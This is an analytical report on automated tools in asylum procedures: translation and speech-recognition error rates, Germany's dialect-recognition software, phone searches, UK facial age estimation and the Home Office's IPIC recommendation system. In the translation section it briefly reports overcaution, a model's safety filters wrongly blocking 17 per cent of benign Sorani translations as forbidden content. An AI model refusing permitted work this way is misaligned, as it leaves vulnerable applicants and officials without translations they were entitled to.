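*chance of at least one false discrepancy = 1 − 0.99³⁰ = 1 − 0.74 = 0.26*

If an applicant gives the same 30 details in two accounts, and translation distorts 1 per cent of the details in one of them, about one truthful applicant in four would have a contradiction in the file that they did nothing to cause. If both accounts are translated with the same error rate, the figure rises to 45 per cent. It rises by the same amount if only one account is translated but the applicant gives 60 details. This is a problem because officials treat detail as a sign of truth. To keep the chance of a contradiction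 below 5 per cent with 30 details and one translated account, the tool could distort no more than about one detail in 600.

If only one in five distortions is serious enough to count against the applicant, the share of applicants affected falls from 26 per cent to about 6. Errors are also unlikely to be independent, because a noisy recording or an unfamiliar dialect will spoil several details in one person's account and none in another's. The average remains 0.3 false discrepancies per claim, but they fall on fewer applicants, and someone with four contradictions looks far more like a liar than someone with one. If a tool makes the same mistake in both of an applicant's accounts, both will be wrong but they won't contradict each other.

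Translation errors also make a contradiction weaker evidence that an applicant is untruthful. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 per cent of truthful applicants and 50 per cent of untruthful ones would contradict themselves under perfect translation. Untruthful applicants would then be five times as likely to do so. If every applicant also had a 26 per cent chance of a false discrepancy, the shares with an apparent contradiction would rise to 33 and 63 per cent (1 − 0.90 × 0.74 and 1 − 0.50 × 0.74), and untruthful applicants would be less than twice as likely to have one. An official who does not know about the translation errors will still treat a contradiction as strong evidence.

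### How well machines translate these languages

The assumption of 1 per cent is reasonable for some languages and far too optimistic for others. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested Google's and Microsoft's translation services on 2,100 sentences, mostly about COVID-19, in 2023, 2025 and 2026, adding five language models in 2026. They scored the output mainly on chrF++, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many short runs of letters and words a translation shares with a reference version. They treated 45 as the minimum for a usable translation, provided that it also passed a second, similar measure. Spanish into English scores about 75.

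Translation into English has improved. Microsoft's score for Dari was 57 in both 2023 and 2025 and reached 63 in 2026. For Ethiopian Tigrinya, OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 37 and its newer GPT-5.4 scored 57. At least one system now produces usable English from Pashto, Dari, Somali and the two main forms of Kurdish, but none does so from Eritrean Tigrinya. No system was fully usable for translating from English into any of these languages. When an officer types questions into a phone, the applicant may therefore receive a garbled question and give an answer that later looks evasive.

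Progress has also been uneven. Google's score for Somali into English fell from 58 in 2023 to 37 in 2025, then recovered to 59. An asylum office that tested the service in 2023 and still relied on the result in 2025 would have had no warning of the drop. When asked for Kurmanji, the Kurdish of Turkey and northern Syria, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini wrote in Sorani, which uses a different script. OpenAI's safety filters blocked 17 per cent of GPT-5.4's translations of Sorani sentences about a pandemic, wrongly classifying them as hate speech or other forbidden content. Statements about torture would probably set off the filters more often.

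Bansal and colleagues also asked four people to rate a sample of translations, because overlap scores do not measure how many mistakes are dangerous. In 168 sentences from Eritrean Tigrinya, the raters found critical errors in 11.3 per cent of Microsoft's translations and 6.6 per cent of Gemini's. For Hindi, no rater found critical errors in more than 2.4 per cent of either system's translations. At Gemini's rate for Tigrinya, a statement of 30 sentences has an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one critical error. The chance of a false contradiction is lower, since critical errors include gibberish that any official would notice, and many sentences contain nothing that an official would compare. Even so, an estimate of one distorted detail in a hundred seems too low for an Eritrean applicant.

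Better models exist than the ones Bansal and colleagues tested. To save money, they ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off and used the small versions of Gemini and Claude. An authority that translates in bulk would have the same incentive. For Tigrinya, the shortage of training text is a deeper problem. Gaim and Park (2025), in *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya*, found that most translation studies used fewer than 20,000 pairs of matching sentences for training, and that mistranslations and omissions were still frequent.

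Errors in numbers matter because officials compare dates closely. *Tigrinya Number Verbalization* (Gaim and Tesfamariam, 2026) tested six language models on writing 100 numbers, dates, times and similar items in Tigrinya words. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, got 65 right, and no model got more than three of the ten clock times right. The weakest got one item right, mainly because it reached its text limit before answering. The marking was strict, so a missing suffix counted as a failure, and the models were writing Tigrinya rather than translating from it. The results are therefore more relevant to using a machine to read a record back to an Eritrean applicant than to translating the applicant's own statement.

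### How well machines hear them

The standard measure for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words that the program replaces, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. It counts every mistake equally, even when some change the meaning more than others. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) illustrates this with the sentence "I was at home". A program that drops "at" and one that turns "I" into "he" both score 25 per cent, but only the second changes who was at home.

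Researchers have recently tested speech recognition programs on several languages that asylum seekers speak, including Pashto (Rahman 2026, *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto*), Kurmanji (Jaff and Mohammadamini 2026, *FLEURS-Kobani*) and Sudanese Arabic (Hamed 2026, *What Is in a WER?*). *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji 2026) covers 20 languages spoken in Africa, but not Somali or Tigrinya. *Unadapted Multilingual ASR on a Garrusi Kurdish Evaluation Set* (2026) tests performance on a dialect the software was not built for. Several of the tests include Whisper, a widely used program from OpenAI. On standard English, good programs often get fewer than 5 per cent of words wrong.

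| Language | Word error rate | Program and type of speech | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pashto | 40–44% | Best general programs, read aloud | Rahman |
| Pashto | 90% or more | Whisper's largest versions, read aloud | Rahman |
| Kurmanji | 28% | Whisper after extra training | Jaff and Mohammadamini |
| Garrusi Kurdish | 98% | Program adapted to Central Kurdish (Sorani) | *Unadapted Multilingual ASR on a Garrusi Kurdish Evaluation Set* |
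| Sudanese Arabic | 67% | Whisper after extra training | Hamed |
| Amharic | 25% | Best of five programs, unscripted | Awobade and colleagues |

Some of these errors are only differences in spelling. When Hamed standardised the Arabic spelling, the error rate of programs trained on one Sudanese collection and tested on another fell by 11 to 13 points. Some varieties of Kurdish pose a similar problem because they have no standard written form. A person reading the transcript would lose less of the meaning than the raw error rates suggest.

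The tests also understate errors in other ways. All the Pashto results come from people reading sentences aloud, and Rahman cites research on comparable languages in which spontaneous speech produced 30 to 80 per cent more errors. A frightened person telling a story out of order is harder to transcribe than a volunteer reading a script. Names and numbers also raise the error rate. The best program in Awobade and colleagues' tests got 16 per cent of words wrong in general speech, 20 per cent in sentences with numbers and 23 per cent in sentences with names. Buyers also have reason to distrust advertised figures, since one Pashto program with a published error rate of 14 per cent reached 35 and 59 per cent when Rahman tried it on other recordings.

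The high error rates matter when software processes the applicant's own speech, as with a dictated statement, a voice message offered as evidence or a translation app at a border post. They do not apply directly to a normal interview with an interpreter, where the software only has to transcribe the English half of the conversation.

### Who uses the tools, and under what rules

It is unclear how much US officials use machine translation. Rest of World cites a 2019 ProPublica report that US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which handles asylum applications, told officers to use Google Translate to vet applicants' social media accounts. Large translation companies contracted by immigration agencies also advertise machine translation, and each agency decides whether to use it. *Machine Translation at the Border*, a summary of reporting by the Guardian, adds that the Department of Homeland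 Security has promised human translators to applicants who speak little English but does not always supply them.

US immigration regulations require anyone who submits a document in another language to attach a full English translation. The translator must certify that the translation is complete and accurate and that they are competent to translate. This makes a person answerable for the translation but does not stop that person from certifying a machine translation. If the rule was followed in the Afghan woman's case, someone certified a translation that contained the wrong pronoun.

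Adensamer and Jung write in *Navigating Technologies in Asylum Procedures in Austria* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the EU's Asylum Procedures Regulation gives applicants a right to human translation in personal interviews, but nothing regulates automated translation in other parts of the procedure. Austrian authorities say they use tools such as DeepL to translate information about countries of origin. Charities told Adensamer and Jung that Austrian border guards and Frontex, the EU's border agency, use translation tools to talk to people on the move. The EU's asylum agency promotes automated translation to shorten face-to-face registration. The EU AI Act adds duties for some migration tools, but its exemption for preparatory work may cover others.

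Contradictions can start when the interview is translated more carefully than the other records in a claim. A registration form that a machine translated in ten minutes becomes the first version of the applicant's story, and an official will compare the interview with it. If the two differ, the official may well treat the earlier, less careful record as more spontaneous.

Applicants' witnesses also use AI translation tools. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) describes a British appeal in October 2026 by a man who said he belonged to Egypt's Muslim Brotherhood. A witness's letter supporting him ended with an offer to adapt it to "a formal affidavit format", which the judge recognised as a chatbot's sentence. The witness explained that he had written the letter in Arabic, translated it with ChatGPT and asked his daughter to compare the two versions. The Home Office's representative argued that the witness's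 evidence went further than the applicant's, but not that the translation made the letter less reliable. If the witness had deleted the chatbot's offer, the people at the hearing might not have known that a machine had translated the letter, and a difference in wording between the two men would then have looked like a difference in what they remembered.

### Interpreters, recordings and read-backs

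Human interpreters produce false contradictions too. Shehadeh (2026), a school pupil writing for the Refugee Law Initiative's blog, interviewed two immigration practitioners, an interpreter and a professional standards body in Britain. One practitioner described a client who gave the same account at two hearings but seemed coherent at one and inconsistent at the other because the interpreter had changed. In another case, an interpreter translated the Arabic word *bab* as "gate" when the speaker meant "door", which prolonged the proceedings. The interpreter Shehadeh interviewed admitted leaving things out under time pressure. Shehadeh also reports that Britain has no compulsory accreditation for asylum interpreters. Four interviews can't show how often this happens, but they do show that human interpreting is not an error-free standard for judging AI translation.

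A fair test would compare machine translation with the interpreter the office would otherwise hire. The studies of machine translation instead score it against a careful written reference. A current program might well translate Sorani or Dari better than a tired agency interpreter who grew up with a different dialect. But a good interpreter can stop and ask the applicant what she means, which the usual translation program doesn't do.

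Someone who knows the language can find both kinds of mistake by listening to a recording. Mirkhail could find the wrong pronoun because surviving documents allowed her to work out what the woman had meant. If an officer and an applicant talk through a phone app at a border and only the English output goes into the file, no translator can check it against the original words later.

Reading the record back to the applicant is cheaper, but it catches some errors better than others. A woman who hears "we hid in the house" in Pashto will object at once. The man whose *bab* became "gate" may not notice the mistake, because the person reading the English back to him can translate "gate" as *bab* again, and the sentence will sound right. A second interpreter or a different program might choose another word and expose the error.

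Officials could prevent most of the harm without rechecking every translation. A refusal usually relies on a handful of contradictions, and a qualified translator could compare those sentences with the original before the official signs the decision. This would take minutes in most cases, as long as the office keeps the original and records which tool or person translated it. The check would have caught the change from "I" to "we", but it would miss errors that make an account vague rather than contradictory.

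In the United States, an interim rule of July 2026 lets asylum officers send people who applied from inside the country to immigration court without interviewing them first. *NYC Public Advocate Opposes Federal Rule Eliminating Interview from Asylum Process* (2026) quotes the government's estimate that 132,167 people a year would lose the interview. Fewer interviews mean fewer accounts to compare, and applicants can still explain themselves to a judge. But MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, objects that the rule lets officers judge credibility from the paper application alone. An applicant with a mistranslated form would then have no chance to explain the error until she was in court, with the government seeking her removal.

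## Software that infers an applicant's origin or age

Some software estimates where an applicant without papers comes from or how old they are. These estimates add new evidence to the file, whereas a bad translation distorts something the applicant said.

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has used a dialect recognition system, DIAS, since 2017. Juliane Beck writes in Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) that no other country uses such software in asylum cases. BAMF tests applicants over 14 who have no identity documents, or whose documents may be forged or improperly obtained. It ran 15,052 tests in 2021, according to the federal government's written answer to opposition MPs, *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (Bundesregierung, 2022). It ran 29,632 in 2022, according to a second answer, *Einsatz von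 IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (Bundesregierung, 2023).

Applicants usually take the test when they lodge their claim, before the main interview. An officer dials an internal number and asks the applicant to describe a picture over the phone, in their mother tongue, for two to three minutes. The software compares the sounds and sentence structure in the recording with statistical models of each dialect. It then gives each dialect a probability, such as 85 per cent Gulf Arabic, 10 per cent Levantine and 5 per cent Maghrebi. The result goes into the case file, and the interviewer uses it to prepare questions about the applicant's origin.

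DIAS covers five broad Arabic dialects (Maghrebi, Egyptian, Levantine, Iraqi and Gulf), as well as Dari and Farsi. BAMF added Pashto in July 2022 and dropped it in April 2023. The stated recognition rate was 78 per cent for Pashto and 73 per cent for Dari and Farsi, which BAMF kept, so poor test results do not obviously explain why it dropped Pashto.

### What the accuracy figure measures

BAMF told Beck that DIAS recognises dialects correctly in up to 85 per cent of cases. For Arabic, the government reported about 80 per cent from 2017 to 2020, 85 per cent after BAMF first retrained the models in 2021, and 87 per cent in 2023.

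These figures come from what the government calls "overall tests". It has not said which recordings BAMF uses in them, how many there are for each dialect, or whether the speakers resemble asylum applicants. Software will usually do better on clear recordings of people who have always lived in one place than on recordings of nervous applicants at a reception centre. If most of the recordings are in a dialect the software recognises easily, the average will also be higher than its accuracy on harder dialects.

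BAMF does not measure errors in real cases. The government says that no "error rate" exists, because the result is only an indication of origin. In its reply to a freedom of information request, *Anfrage nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz* (2022), BAMF says that no linguist or native speaker rechecks the results. If doubts remain after the interview, BAMF can send a new recording of about 30 minutes to an outside expert. Comparing those expert reports with the software's results would give a rough idea of its errors on difficult cases, but the government does not count the reports.

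The Nuremberg technical university evaluated DIAS in 2024, but as of June 2026 the results were unpublished and had no release date. *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (Mrkaja, 2025) reports that Tobias Bocklet, a researcher at the university, gave accuracy figures at a BAMF event in June 2024: 86 per cent for the software and just under 77 per cent for human experts. This difference would be a strong argument for the software, since several European countries rely on human language analysts, but the comparison depends on details that only the full evaluation can provide, such as who the experts were, how much speech they heard and whether they could answer that they did not know.

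Linguists have a more basic objection. Mark Liberman directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, the American organisation that supplied most of BAMF's training recordings. He told Mrkaja that languages and dialects have no sharp boundaries and that many people mix several. In AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*, he calls drawing clear lines between spoken Farsi, Dari and Pashto "probably pretty much hopeless", though he stresses that he is no expert on them. His doubt is more justified for Farsi and Dari, which are varieties of one language, than for Pashto.

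Border regions are a particular problem. A BAMF official gave the sociologist Stephan Scheel the example of Daraa, a Syrian city near Jordan, where people on both sides of the border speak the same dialect. DIAS cannot tell a Syrian from a Jordanian there, although the distinction may decide the claim. People on long journeys also pick up the speech of the places they live in. A Syrian citizen who grew up in Cairo may sound Egyptian. Manzotti points out in *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers' country of origin* that speech shows where someone has lived among other speakers, whereas the relevant fact in refugee law is their nationality.

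These difficult cases are probably more common among the people BAMF tests than in an ordinary collection of recordings. As Beck notes, the office would not need the software if it already knew what dialect someone spoke.

### How many flagged applicants are truthful

Even a fairly accurate test can flag more honest people than dishonest ones if most people are honest. Suppose BAMF tests 1,000 applicants, 900 of whom tell the truth about their origin, and the software gets 15 per cent of results wrong in both groups. It then contradicts 135 of the truthful applicants (900 × 0.15) and 85 of the 100 untruthful ones (100 × 0.85). That makes 220 flagged applicants, and

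*share of flagged applicants who told the truth = 135 ÷ (135 + 85) = 0.61*

In this example, 61 per cent of the people whose account the software contradicts are telling the truth. An official who hears that the software is 85 per cent accurate could easily assume that a flagged applicant is 85 per cent likely to be lying, when the actual likelihood is 39 per cent.

The result is still useful because a flagged applicant is about four times as likely to be untruthful as the average applicant, which is a good reason to ask more questions. The software also supports the accounts of 780 people, of whom 765 (98 per cent) are truthful. That support can help an applicant who has no papers.

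The 10 per cent share of untruthful applicants is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. The result also depends on the error rate and on whether untruthful applicants speak a different dialect from the one expected of people from the country they claim. A Jordanian who claims to be Syrian speaks Levantine Arabic, as a Syrian would, so the software would flag him only by mistake.

| Assumptions | Truthful people flagged | Untruthful people flagged | Share of flagged people who are truthful |
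|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 135 | 85 | 61% |
| 30% of applicants are untruthful | 105 | 255 | 29% |
| 5% of results are wrong | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 27% of results are wrong, as in BAMF's tests for Dari and Farsi | 243 | 73 | 77% |
| Half of the untruthful speak the expected dialect | 135 | 50 | 73% |

Human analysts with Bocklet's accuracy of 77 per cent would do worse than the software. Under the original assumptions, they would wrongly flag 207 truthful applicants, and 73 per cent of the people they flagged would be truthful.

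In 2022, 22 per cent of DIAS results did not support the applicant's account, the same share as in the original example. This match does not confirm the example, because an error rate of 5 per cent, with 19 per cent of applicants untruthful, would also produce about 22 per cent. In that case, fewer than one in five flagged people would be truthful.

The figures for each nationality are more informative. In the first half of 2022, the results failed to support the claimed origin of only 3 per cent of Moroccans and 4 per cent of Algerians. The software therefore cannot have wrongly contradicted 15 per cent of truthful people in those groups, so the example is too pessimistic for them. The figure for Syrians was 29 per cent, either because the software makes more mistakes with them or because more people falsely claim to be Syrian. A shortage of training data is an unlikely explanation, because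 BAMF had more than three times as many recordings for Levantine as for any other Arabic dialect.

The results did not support the stated origins of 71 per cent of Sudanese and 72 per cent of Yemeni applicants, and DIAS has no separate model for Sudanese or Yemeni Arabic. These percentages may come from very few people, since 12 out of 17 and 13 out of 18 would round to them. But the Yemeni figure was 9 per cent in 2021, and chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise, though the retraining of the models might.

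### How much weight the result carries

The government's main reply to criticism is that DIAS results can neither confirm nor refute an applicant's origin and have no value as proof. Officials consider them together with the interview, as one indication among several. If a result contradicts the applicant, the interviewer has to raise it. This is a real safeguard. No published figures show how many flagged applicants BAMF later refuses. AlgorithmWatch says the software has strongly influenced some cases, but gives no details.

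The software's result can fairly be called one indication among several when an applicant also has a birth certificate and school records, but many of the people BAMF tests have no such documents. Beck points out that dialect is then often the only reliable information on origin apart from the applicant's own statements. BAMF could not tell Beck exactly how it weighs the result, and Beck found that staff lack proper training in the software's limits.

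The result can also affect the interview. Manzotti argues that an interviewer who has seen a contradictory result will find it hard to stay neutral. The extra questions give a truthful applicant more chances to make a mistake, and the refusal letter could then cite a wrong answer about Aleppo without mentioning DIAS.

BAMF could test this by hiding the result from a random half of interviewers until they had finished the interview and recorded their view of the applicant's origin. Experiments on officials in other fields give some idea of how much people defer to software, but they cannot show what happens in these interviews.

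An applicant can dispute the result at the interview but has no right to an expert analysis, which only BAMF can order. BAMF has also refused to release its data protection assessment of DIAS because it fears that applicants could learn how the system works and practise the speech of a country that improves their chances. That may justify keeping technical details secret, but it does not justify withholding error rates for each dialect, because those would not help anyone fake an accent.

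BAMF also uses software that estimates how common an applicant's name is in different Arabic-speaking countries. In 2022 the results supported the applicant's account in 26 per cent of cases, failed to support it in 25 per cent and gave no usable indication in the rest. Officials should be careful about treating the name and the dialect as independent evidence, because a family from a border region may have both a name and a dialect that are common across the border.

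The EU's asylum agency has a ten-year plan to build a shared language assessment system, in which AI would do the first check and human analysts the second. The AI tool would in principle count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Manzotti expects border authorities to use it during the short screening that precedes the asylum procedure. A wrong result could then send someone into a faster procedure with fewer safeguards before they have explained their claim.

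### Reading applicants' phones

German law also lets BAMF demand the phone of an applicant who has no valid passport. Software copies data from the phone and produces a report on the countries the applicant called most, the languages of their messages, their location history and their account names. This evidence can mislead too, because a Syrian whose relatives fled to Turkey will probably have called there often.

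BAMF used to copy the data on people's phones routinely when they registered. The law allows officials to analyse a phone only if they cannot establish identity and nationality by less intrusive means. In February 2023, Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled in *Voraussetzungen der Auswertung digitaler Datenträger im Asylverfahren* (2023) that copying the data already counts as analysis. Officials therefore have to consider other means before they copy a phone, not just before they read the report. Palmiotto and Ozkul call the judgment a landmark in *Like Handing My Whole Life Over*. The judgment did not concern DIAS, which has a separate legal basis.

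BAMF then introduced a check by a lawyer before officials ask for the phone's access codes. The lawyer considers whether an expired passport, an identity card or a driving licence would be enough. BAMF does not count the asylum interview as a less intrusive means, so it may copy a phone before anyone has asked the applicant detailed questions about their home.

Parliament has since changed the law to treat copying and analysis as separate steps. Mrkaja reported in January 2025 that BAMF was still copying data from the phones of applicants without passports at registration and storing it in case it was needed later. The civil liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) was still pursuing a complaint it had filed with the federal data protection commissioner in February 2021. It argues that the law does not set clear enough limits on what officials may copy and on what grounds.

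BAMF says that phone data can help people without papers support their account, and a location history covering several years in Aleppo would do so. But 73 per cent of phone analyses in the first half of 2023 produced nothing usable, so in most cases BAMF searched private messages and contacts without learning anything about where the applicant came from. Government figures from 2022 suggest that the analyses contradicted the stated identity in only about 3 per cent of cases.

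### Estimating age from a photograph

The British Home Office plans to use software that estimates age from a photograph of a person's face. It would be used when someone arrives without documents and officers doubt their claim to be under 18. The Home Office's guide *Facial age estimation* (May 2026) describes testing throughout 2026, with use at the border planned for 2027. Ministers had originally aimed for 2026, according to EIN's *Home Office to trial AI estimation tool for assessing age*. Biometric Update's *UK selects Cognitec for facial age estimation in asylum assessments* reports that the German company Cognitec will supply the software under a three-year contract worth £322,000.

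The guide acknowledges that even the best systems have an error margin of about 2.5 years for people aged 16 to 18. If this is the average size of the error, and errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, the software would estimate that about 37 per cent of people who have just turned 17 and about 26 per cent of those who have just turned 16 are 18 or older.

Officials could reduce these errors by setting a higher threshold. Shops that use the technology often ask for proof of age from anyone who appears to be under 25. With the same error margin, the software would class fewer than 1 per cent of 17-year-olds as 25 or older. But it would class only about 6 per cent of 20-year-olds and 17 per cent of 22-year-olds as 25 or older, so it would identify few of the young adults whom officers are most likely to mistake for children. Shop customers can also prove their age with a passport,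 which these applicants do not have.

*Asylum by Algorithm*, a 2026 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, analysed test data that the US standards institute NIST had published on Cognitec's age-estimation software. In photographs from the US border, the software classified more than two thirds of 16-year-olds as adults. Across all four of NIST's sets of photographs, it classified more than half of 16-year-old West Africans as adults, but fewer than a quarter of Eastern Europeans of the same age.

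Lighthouse Reports also obtained a leaked Home Office evaluation of software from seven companies. On average, the best performer estimated 17-year-olds to be 18 or older. Its errors were twice as large for people from sub-Saharan Africa as for other groups, and averaged 4.6 years for sub-Saharan girls. An error of that size could cause a 14-year-old girl to be classified as an adult. The evaluators suspected that the stress of the journey also makes people look older, but could not test this systematically. The software would be least accurate for the group it assessed most often, since sub-Saharan Africans were the largest group whose age officials questioned in 2025.

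Officers already make mistakes without the software. The borders inspector found in 2025 that the existing system needed improvement. The Home Office argues that an estimate with known limits would let officers test their own judgement. Under the current rule, officers may treat an undocumented person as an adult without further inquiry only if two of them independently conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" someone significantly over 18. In other disputed cases, they must treat the person as a child and refer them to a local authority for a fuller assessment. A Home Office spokesperson confirmed in *The UK Will Scan Asylum-Seekers' Faces for Age Checks* that this approach will continue in uncertain cases.

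The rule offers good protection if officers follow it, since an estimate of 19 would fall far short of the test. But if both officers see the same estimate before they decide, their judgements are no longer independent. The Home Office could avoid this by having each officer record a view before seeing the estimate. It could also publish the threshold it intends to use and the share of children in each group whom the software would place above it.

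Mistakes in either direction can harm children. If officers treat an adult as a child, that adult may go to live or study among children. If they treat a child as an adult, the child may have to share a bedroom with adult strangers, and the authorities can detain and forcibly remove the child. The British Association of Social Workers warns in Local Government Lawyer's *Home Office unveils plans to implement facial age estimation technology* that the software will lead to "major safeguarding mistakes". A caseworker who thinks the child lied about their age may also doubt the rest of the asylum claim. The officers' decision ends the inquiry into the child's age, so the mistake may never be discovered unless a lawyer, charity or social worker takes up the case.

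## Recommendations to detain or remove people in the United Kingdom and the United States

A dialect test or an age estimate gives an official one more piece of evidence, but some immigration enforcement tools recommend what to do with a person, such as detaining them when they next report to the authorities.

The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which it first piloted in 2016. The fullest public account of it is Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a legal complaint from a London campaign group that spent a year requesting documents. The complaint relies largely on the Home Office's own training manuals and data protection assessment, parts of which officials blacked out before release, but it presents the department's conduct in the worst light, as complaints usually do.

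### What IPIC recommends

IPIC applies "business rules", which are sets of conditions for including or excluding records. If a person's record meets a rule's conditions, IPIC recommends a particular action for that person. A hypothetical rule might select everyone who has lost their last appeal, holds a valid passport and must report to an office within two weeks, unless they have a new claim pending. The real conditions are secret. Managers assign the recommendations to groups of caseworkers and, for some sets of rules, can filter the recommendations by the person's age, nationality or reporting date.

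Privacy International identified six sets of rules from the manuals. The last column shows how long a caseworker has to change a decision about a recommendation.

| Set of rules | What an accepted recommendation can lead to | Time to change an acceptance / a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Returns preparation | Steps towards removal (details withheld) | 5 days / 20 days |
| Failed EU Settlement Scheme cases | Withheld; probably detention or removal | Until the next weekly batch |
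| Digital reporting | Reporting to the Home Office digitally | 5 days / 20 days |
| Reporting and offender management | Voluntary departure, an emergency travel document, or detention when the person reports | 5 days / 20 days |
| Tracing | Action against people who have lost contact (details withheld) | 5 days / 20 days |
| Sanctions | Sharing details with bodies such as the health service or benefits department | Unclear |

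IPIC processes data from across the immigration system, including nationality, travel documents, criminal record, past detention, associations with other people and barriers to removal. It also processes data from electronic tags and markers of health and vulnerability such as "Known Suicide Attempt". Health data can protect people if a rule uses it to keep seriously ill people out of detention. It is harder to see why the Home Office needs health data to decide whether to send a person's details to the benefits department.

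A rule that works as intended can also produce a bad recommendation if the record it uses is wrong. Privacy International pointed out in 2024 that the Home Office had listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. Those affected are unlikely to find out that such an error led to a recommendation, because the department's privacy notices do not mention IPIC.

The Home Office's equality assessment describes filtering cases to fill charter flights. The nationality filter is useful for this because a flight to one country can only take people whom that country will admit. But managers could also use it to prioritise one nationality for detention at a reporting centre over people of other nationalities with similar histories who report there on the same day.

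### Why rejecting a recommendation takes more explaining

The Home Office's *IPIC Reporting and Offender Management (ROM) User Guide* (2023) describes a list of recommendations that shows each person's nationality, gender and reporting date. A caseworker who opens a record can accept the recommendation, reject it or place it on hold. Accepting requires no explanation, but a caseworker who rejects a recommendation must choose a reason from a drop-down list, which includes "reason not listed". Under most sets of rules, a written explanation is optional. After a rejection, the caseworker must also update other databases so that IPIC does not recommend the same person again.

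This difference can change decisions even if caseworkers have no particular faith in the program. Suppose a caseworker thinks that a recommendation has a probability *q* of being wrong. Give a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection the same cost of 1, and let *e* be the extra trouble of rejecting. The expected cost of accepting is *q*, and the expected cost of rejecting is (1 − *q*) + *e*. A caseworker who chooses the lower cost rejects only if

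*q > (1 + e) ÷ 2*

If rejecting takes no extra trouble, the caseworker rejects any recommendation that is more likely wrong than right. If the extra trouble, *e*, is 0.2, the caseworker rejects only those that are at least 60 per cent likely to be wrong. Suppose that 800 of 10,000 recommendations are between 50 and 60 per cent likely to be wrong. Caseworkers then accept 800 recommendations they would otherwise have rejected, and if their doubts are accurate, about 440 of those people should not have faced the action. Changing the form to remove the extra trouble would help, but training against automation bias would not, because the extra trouble did not affect how caseworkers judged each case.

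Treating wrong acceptances and wrong rejections as equally bad also favours the tool too much. Detaining someone wrongly is usually worse than leaving a suitable case for another month. If a wrong acceptance is three times as bad as a wrong rejection, a caseworker should reject any recommendation with more than a 25 per cent chance of being wrong. On that view, the Home Office should require caseworkers to give a reason for accepting a recommendation, rather than for rejecting one as it does now.

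Nobody has published a measurement of *e*, and it may be small, because choosing from a list takes seconds. Caseworkers chose "not listed" so often that a Home Office evaluation recommended changing the options, which suggests that many chose it because it was quickest. Accepting also creates work later, because someone has to enter the action in the main casework system. If the same caseworker has to do that, accepting could take longer overall than rejecting.

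The record a rejection leaves may matter more than the time it takes. A manager can question the reason given for a rejection, but an acceptance comes with no reason to examine. Under the sanctions rules, managers must alert the team that runs the business rules if "too many cases have been rejected". Privacy International mentions no similar alert for acceptances. Caseworkers who want to avoid attention therefore have an incentive to accept recommendations, although the Home Office says it sets no targets for either choice.

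The Home Office asks staff why they reject recommendations so that it can find faults in the rules and the data, which is sensible. But because it learns only why they disagree, its records do not show whether an acceptance was careful or careless. Asking for reasons in a random tenth of acceptances would help to distinguish the two and would add little work.

Privacy International also objects to giving staff 20 days to change a rejection but only five to change an approval. This is a weaker argument about caseworkers' incentives, because someone who knows they can reverse a rejection for 20 days might be more willing to make one. The time limits matter more when somebody has made a mistake, because staff have less time to withdraw a wrongly approved action than to approve a wrongly rejected one. They may still be able to stop a wrongly approved action later in the main casework system.

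The only disclosed evidence on acceptance rates is a line in the Home Office's evaluation about an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier ways of working, given without figures. The rise could mean that IPIC finds more suitable cases than staff found by hand, or that caseworkers check its suggestions less carefully. The Home Office could find out by adding cases it knows to be unsuitable and counting how many of them caseworkers accept.

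### Fixed rules instead of machine learning

According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) on a dispute over what the Home Office had to disclose about IPIC, the department told the regulator that the system is not trained on data, does no profiling and only provides recommendations. It said staff are encouraged to reject a recommendation when the action is not appropriate. The regulator accepted this explanation and agreed that publishing the remaining details could help people to avoid enforcement. But its ruling was about freedom of information, and it did not assess how well caseworkers review the recommendations.

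The Home Office also said that it does not use IPIC in decisions to impose removal directions, grant bail or set bail conditions. Privacy International accepts that this is technically true. For instance, digital reporting is a way of meeting a bail condition, not a condition itself. But the Home Office had earlier told the borders inspector that the actions covered by IPIC included "detention on reporting". According to the Home Office's *IPIC Business Rules Support Service Order Form*, the program allows the department to "recommend and prioritise interventions". Another of its contracts defines an intervention as a set of tasks to help remove someone from the country.

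Fixed rules have advantages over machine learning. A person can read and change them, while a trained model can pick up patterns that nobody chose, such as treating a particular postcode as a sign of risk. After the Windrush scandal, in which the Home Office wrongly treated long-settled Caribbean migrants as illegal immigrants, the department suspended its sanctions for three months. By January 2020 it was sharing data in bulk only on people born after 1 January 1989, which excluded the Windrush generation. Staff also checked a sample of 100 cases a month, and rechecked each match before another department could consider a sanction.

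These advantages do little to reduce the extra effort of rejecting a recommendation rather than accepting it. That effort is the same whether a fixed rule or a trained model produced the recommendation. Simple rules also do not help the people affected unless those people can read them. A lawyer who knew the conditions in a rule could show that a client did not meet them, but a lawyer who does not know the conditions can only challenge the action that follows.

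### Reviews of GPS tags

The Home Office built a related program, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, for people it tracks by GPS. British law requires the department to monitor people on immigration bail who face deportation, unless this would be impractical or breach their human rights. Officials review each case every three months. They began using the tool in these reviews in November 2022, as a stopgap until IPIC could replace it.

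The program first calculated a "harm score" related to the person's offence. The score determined the minimum time the person had to wear an ankle tag before switching to a handheld tracker, which requires fingerprints several times a day. For someone in the second-highest of five tiers, typically with a six-year sentence, the guideline was 12 months on the tag and 30 months on the handheld tracker. Privacy International found no sign that caseworkers could change the score.

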